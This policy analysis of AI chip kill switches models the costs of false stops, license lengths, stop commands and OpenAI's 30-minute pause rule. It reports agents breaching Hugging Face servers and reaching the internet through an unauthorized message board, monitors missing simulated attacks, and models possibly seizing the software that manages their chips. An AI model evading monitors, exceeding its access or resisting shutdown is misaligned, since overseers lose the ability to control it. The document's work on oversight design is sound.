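The simplest estimate multiplies the number of chips by their hourly rental price and by the hours they stand idle. Prices depend on who is measuring. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian article on the rental market, quotes two indexes for Nvidia's B200. Ornn puts it at $8.92 an hour and SemiAnalysis at $6.62, up from $6.38 and $5.52 three months earlier. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives a median advertised price of $5.45 for GPUs released since 2024 and $1.60 for the generation that includes the H100. (The newer group contains a consumer graphics card, which probably lowers its median.)

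At $6.62 per chip-hour, a million B200s cost $6.62 million an hour, or $159 million a day. The loss continues after the authorizer comes back because, under Petrie's 2025 design, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need a billion new licenses. An authorizer that can sign 23,000 a second would take 12 hours to sign them all. If the chips restarted at an even rate, the average chip would wait six hours. A large training cluster would also need about ten minutes to restart and ten more to repeat lost work.

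| Part of a one-day false stop | Hours lost per chip | Cost for a million B200s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting for the authorizer to recover | 24 | $159 million |
| Waiting for new licenses (average) | 6 | $40 million |
| Restarting and repeating lost work | 0.3 | $2 million |
| Total | 30.3 | $201 million |

The last two costs don't shrink when the stop is shorter. If the licenses on a million chips ran out one minute before the authorizer recovered, the stop would still cost about $42 million. An authorizer should therefore have plenty of spare signing capacity, or let one signature cover all the blocks on a chip. At the same signing speed, it could then sign for a million chips in less than a minute.

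The systems that monitor a safeguard can also cause outages. OpenAI's services went down for more than four hours on December 11, 2024, and BestHub traces the outage to a newly deployed monitoring service.

The $201 million leaves out the losses of people who depend on the chips. Customers usually value a service at more than they pay for it, and a hospital that loses a model during the working day could lose far more than the rent. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organizations to plan for a shutdown, which could disrupt daily operations around the world. The calculation also assumes that prices would stay the same if a million chips stopped working. Сизов quotes a cloud company head's guess that a new US rule against serving Chinese customers will free about a gigawatt of computing, roughly the power a million B200s use, without causing a glut. The market may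 be able to absorb a gradual change of that size, but if all the chips stopped at once, their customers would immediately start bidding for replacements.

Rental prices could also overstate the loss. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the price of AI tokens, the units of text that companies charge for, has fallen sharply this year while GPU rents have risen. A company that earns less from a chip-hour than the chip costs to rent would lose less revenue than the figures in the table.

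For training, the main loss is delay. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its newest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that securing its research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no dollar figure. OpenAI could choose when to pause and what its staff would do in the meantime, so an unexpected stop of the same length would probably cause greater losses.

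Finally, the sum leaves out sales that chipmakers would lose if foreign buyers distrusted chips with a switch. Those losses could occur even if no chip ever stopped by mistake.

### When a dead-man switch is worth its cost

A dead-man switch is worth having if the harm it prevents in an average year exceeds the cost of its false stops:

p·q·H > f·D·c

Here p is the chance that somebody will need to stop the chips in a given year, q is the chance that only expiry would stop them, and H is the harm that stopping them avoids. On the other side, f is the number of false stops a year, D is the hours each one lasts, and c is the cost per hour.

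Stopping a million B200s for six hours twice a year, at $6.62 million an hour, would cost about $79 million. If p is 1% and q is 50%, the switch pays for itself when H is more than about $16 billion.

Because q is close to zero for a cooperative data center and close to one for smuggled chips, the same switch can be a good idea for exported chips and a poor one for chips used domestically.

The larger disagreement is about p and H. The three people in this table all accept the $79 million and a q of 50%.

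| Outlook | p | H | Expected benefit per year | Benefit ÷ cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubts that AI is very dangerous | 0.1% | $1 billion | $0.5 million | 0.006 |
| Expects serious but limited incidents | 1% | $10 billion | $50 million | 0.6 |
| Fears a catastrophe | 5% | $1 trillion | $25 billion | 315 |

The doubter would still reject the switch if false stops cost a hundredth as much, and the person who fears a catastrophe would still want it if they cost 300 times as much. Better measurements of false stops could change only the middle person's mind. This probably explains why the two sides of the public debate rarely answer each other's arguments. Petrie gives the example of a laboratory discovering that a common way of developing AI leads to power-seeking systems that can create biological weapons. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously will find Nvidia's and Castro's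 objections about cost and trust fairly minor. Nvidia and Castro have little reason to accept even a modest cost if they think such an emergency is very unlikely.

Smuggling is easier to judge because it is already happening. If three chips in every 100 are smuggled, roughly Epoch AI's central estimate, and license expiry would stop them all, licensing would deny smugglers 3 × 8,760 = 26,280 chip-hours a year. The other 97 chips would lose 1,164 hours to two six-hour false stops. Licensing would then be worthwhile if preventing an hour of smuggled computing were worth more than about 4% of the value of an hour of lawful computing. If hoarding and tampering let half the smuggled chips keep running, the threshold would be about 9%.

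A government that gives up chip sales to keep computing power out of China presumably values that computing at more than 9%. But the calculation leaves out the cost of designing the chips and the sales lost to distrust, and the switches would not affect chips already in China.

AI companies already give up much more computing for safety than they would lose to the false stops in this example. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% of the computing used by the models it monitors, although the figure varies a lot between tasks. Two six-hour stops would take 0.14% of a year. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because operators can plan for a steady 20%, while a stop hits every customer at once.

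### The best license length

A longer license makes false stops rarer but lets a dangerous chip run longer. Petrie (2024) suggests choosing the number of licenses to limit the burden on owners while keeping the ability to halt chips in an emergency, but doesn't explain how to balance the two, which can be done with a simple model.

Suppose owners renew their chips' licenses continuously, so every chip has V hours left when contact ends. Outages happen f times a year and last m hours on average. In the simplest case, an outage's chance of ending in the next hour doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. The share of outages longer than V is then e<sup>−V/m</sup>, and these last another m hours on average after the chips stop. If each hour of stopped chips costs c, false stops cost f·c·m·e<sup>−V/m</sup> a year.

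Against this stands the cutoff delay. With probability p, the authorizer needs to stop the chips that year and has to wait V hours, each of which does harm worth h. The expected yearly cost of both together is

p·h·V + f·c·m·e<sup>−V/m</sup>.

Lengthening the license by an hour adds p·h to the cost of delay and takes f·c·e<sup>−V/m</sup> off the cost of false stops. The total is lowest where these are equal:

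V = m·ln(f·c ÷ (p·h)).

Suppose there are two outages a year, averaging six hours each, and stopped chips cost $2 million an hour (a million older chips at $2 an hour each). Suppose also that there is a 1% yearly chance of needing to stop the chips, and that each hour of delay does $10 million of harm. Then f·c is $4 million and p·h is $100,000. The ratio is 40, and its natural logarithm is about 3.69. Multiplying that by the six-hour average gives a best license length of about 22 hours.

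| License length | Yearly cost of delay | Yearly cost of false stops | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 hours | $0 | $24.0 million | $24.0 million |
| 6 hours | $0.6 million | $8.8 million | $9.4 million |
| 12 hours | $1.2 million | $3.2 million | $4.4 million |
| 22 hours | $2.2 million | $0.6 million | $2.8 million |
| 48 hours | $4.8 million | Almost $0 | $4.8 million |
| 7 days | $16.8 million | Almost $0 | $16.8 million |

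With these inputs, a license that is 12 hours too short costs more than one that is 12 hours too long, so an authorizer who is unsure should lean toward a longer license. A week is much too long, but it would be about right if outages averaged 46 hours.

Because of the logarithm, disagreements about danger affect the choice of whether to have a license much more than how long it should last. Someone who thinks each hour of delay is ten times less harmful would want a 36-hour license instead of a 22-hour one, and someone who thinks it is a thousand times less harmful would want about 64 hours. The average length of an outage matters more, since doubling it doubles the best license length. A satellite link that cut the average outage to two hours would shorten the best license to about seven hours.

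The best license length is zero when p·h is at least as large as f·c. With the other inputs unchanged, that happens once an hour of delay does $400 million of harm. The chips should then stop as soon as they lose contact, much like the ones Nitzberg imagined, which need a message every minute. As p approaches zero, the best length grows without limit and licenses become pointless.

In the model, every hour of delay is equally harmful. If an attack does most of its damage in the first hour, a chip with a 22-hour license would be nearly as dangerous as one with a week-long license. Only a very fast kill command, not license expiry, could help against such an attack.

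### Rare, long outages

Real outages may not follow the simple pattern in the model. Most network and server failures are short, but a few last much longer. For example, an expired Let's Encrypt certificate took five days to discover and replace.

The method still works without that assumption. Each extra hour of license length adds p·h to the cost of delay and saves an hour of idle chips in every outage that outlasts the license. At the best length, the share of outages that outlast the license is therefore p·h ÷ (f·c). In the example that share is one in 40, so the authorizer needs to know the length that only 2.5% of outages exceed.

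If 90% of outages average two hours and 10% average 42, the overall average is still six hours, but the best license lasts about 58 hours. An authorizer that knew only the average would choose 22 hours. Timed drills would help estimate how long common outages last, but a short series would probably miss the rare, long ones that matter most here.

Short licenses also have practical limits that the model leaves out. Owners can't renew licenses continuously, and even hourly renewals for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would require about 278,000 signatures a second. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip with 100 spare eFuses could accept only one license every 18 days over five years.

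For chips without enough secure memory, Petrie suggests using nonces instead of a permanent record of old licenses. But a chip that restarted during an outage would then have to wait for the authorizer.

### Adding a kill signal

An authorizer can combine the designs. A chip could obey a stop command and also stop when its license runs out. The command would quickly stop the chips it could reach, and the rest would stop when their licenses expired.

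Suppose the command in the 22-hour example would work nine times out of ten. Expiry is then needed only in the tenth case, which cuts p·h from $100,000 to $10,000. The best license length becomes 36 hours, and the expected yearly cost falls from $2.8 million to about $0.4 million. Honest owners get longer licenses, and the authorizer can still stop most chips within minutes.

But the receiver can also cause false stops. Mistakenly stopping all the chips for a day would cost $48 million at $2 million an hour. One such mistake every 20 years would cancel the saving of $2.4 million a year. Combining the designs also gives attackers a second key to steal.

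The receiver is useful mainly when an operator wants to stop its chips but has lost control of the software that manages them, perhaps to the model running on them. Forzani's circuit suits this situation because software can't address it. The receiver is less useful in other cases, because a cooperative operator that still controls its chips can stop them when the authorizer phones, and a smuggler will block the command.

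A command that expires would limit the damage from mistakes. The chip could stop for two hours and then restart, with its remaining allowance intact, unless it received another valid command. A single mistaken or forged command would then cost $4 million instead of $48 million. Someone who had stolen the key could still keep the chips stopped by sending more commands. Someone who controlled the network could block the later commands, and the chips would then restart after two hours and run until their license ran out.

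### Making expiry less abrupt

The other additions to a licensing system also solve one problem and create another.

| Addition | What it prevents | What it risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staggered expiry | Every chip stopping in the same hour | Some chips stop early, which can stall a training run |
| Reserve authorizers | A false stop when one authorizer breaks down or wrongly refuses | A smuggler has to deceive or rob only one of them |
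| Longer licenses for essential users | Outages stopping hospitals and power companies | Stolen or hijacked chips from those users run longer |
| Reduced speed before a full halt | A sudden and complete loss of service | Smugglers and dangerous models get extra computing |

It works best to stagger license expiry between clusters, with all the licenses in a cluster expiring together. If the authorizer spread license lengths evenly between 16 and 28 hours instead of giving every cluster 22, the expected cost of false stops would rise by about 18%, or roughly $100,000 a year in the example. But when the first clusters stopped, everyone else would learn that renewal had failed and have up to 12 hours to fix it. The authorizer would also have fewer chips to restart at once. Owners would argue over who got the 16-hour licenses, so the authorizer might need to rotate them.

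In theory, a reserve authorizer can greatly reduce downtime. If two authorizers are each out of service for 12 hours a year and fail independently, both will be down together for about one minute a year. If 5% of their outages have a shared cause, that rises to about 36 minutes. Either authorizer can license a chip alone, unlike the parties in quorum signing, so both have to refuse to stop a chip. Limiting the reserve to short emergency licenses for chips that the main authorizer recently approved would make it less useful to smugglers. The reserve would need an up-to-date list of refusals, but an outage could prevent the latest ones from reaching it.

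Hospitals have a good claim to longer licenses, but the formula supports a smaller extension than they might ask for. If stopping an essential user's chips does 100 times as much harm as stopping the same number of ordinary ones, the best license length rises by about 28 hours, to 50 hours. With the rarer, longer outages described above, it rises to about ten and a half days. Justifying a year-long license would require a far larger difference in harm. Many hospitals also use models that run in shared data centers, where the same chip may serve a doctor and, a second later, an advertising agency. To cover these hospitals, the authorizer would have to give the whole data center longer licenses or have the cloud company set chips aside for essential users.

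Reduced speed gives an honest owner time to adjust. A chip could run at half speed for 24 hours after its license ended and then halt. This would give a smuggler the same total computing as 12 extra hours at full speed. A hospital would probably prefer the 24 hours at half speed, because it could keep urgent services running and suspend the rest. A training run would gain nothing from the longer, slower period. Slowing a model that is attacking other computers may not help much either. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's simulated break-ins took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so at half speed it would still have finished within 11 hours.

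Software can stop AI more selectively than a chip license can. Axios reports that MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account. Mistakenly stopping a single agent does little harm. A chip license can't target one agent because the chip can't distinguish one agent's calculations from another's.

### OpenAI's pause rule

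OpenAI now has staff apply the fail-safe principle to its own experiments. After the Hugging Face breach, it expanded the automated systems that monitor its models' reasoning and actions. These systems page the safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

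OpenAI's responders therefore need evidence to let the activity continue, and if they are uncertain, it stops. An official deciding whether to send a kill signal might instead wait for more evidence while an attack continued.

OpenAI says its teams are "expected" to pause, while SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the pause as required. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that this expectation applies only to the most severe alerts. The 30 minutes start when the page goes out. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something worrying, so an hour could pass before anyone is expected to act.

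An hour would still be a great improvement. OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and the company began stopping the evaluations on July 19. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent use an unauthorized message board and reach the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know about the message board. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But it used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behavior, so the monitors may do less well on something new. A rule for responding to alerts also can't help if the monitors miss an attack. Axios reports that in Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring, half of 40 simulated attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitors caught only eight every time.

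The current rule also depends on someone answering the page. If nobody responds, the experiment continues, just as a kill-signal chip keeps running when no signal arrives. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company is working on a system that would terminate evaluations when the people it pages don't respond within a short time, which would be a true dead-man switch. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

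OpenAI's developer documentation describes a monitor that can end a customer's conversation by itself when it finds a potential problem. The documentation warns that the monitor may flag legitimate activity, but such a mistake interrupts only one conversation. Leaving the decision to people makes more sense when a mistake would interrupt a whole training run.

Pausing an experiment is fairly cheap. A two-hour pause on 10,000 B200s costs about $132,000 in computing. If there were 50 false alarms for every real one, and responders couldn't clear ten of them in time, OpenAI would spend about $1.3 million on mistaken pauses for each real problem it caught. This example is only an illustration, because OpenAI's August posts don't include a false-alarm rate, but it suggests why a company might accept such a strict rule for its own research.

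A chip authorizer would find the rule harder to follow than OpenAI does. OpenAI's responders can look at the experiment and the model's reasoning, while an authorizer would have half an hour to judge a customer it might know only from an application form. The customer would also bear the losses from a mistaken pause, whereas OpenAI bears its own.

Expiring licenses allow a gentler response to an alert. The authorizer could stop renewing the licenses of the chips involved until its staff cleared the customer. If the licenses had 22 hours left, the staff would have that long to investigate, and an honest customer they cleared in time would lose only some of its protection against an outage. That delay hardly matters for a suspected smuggler, but if the alert was about an attack in progress, the authorizer would also need to phone the operator or send a stop command.
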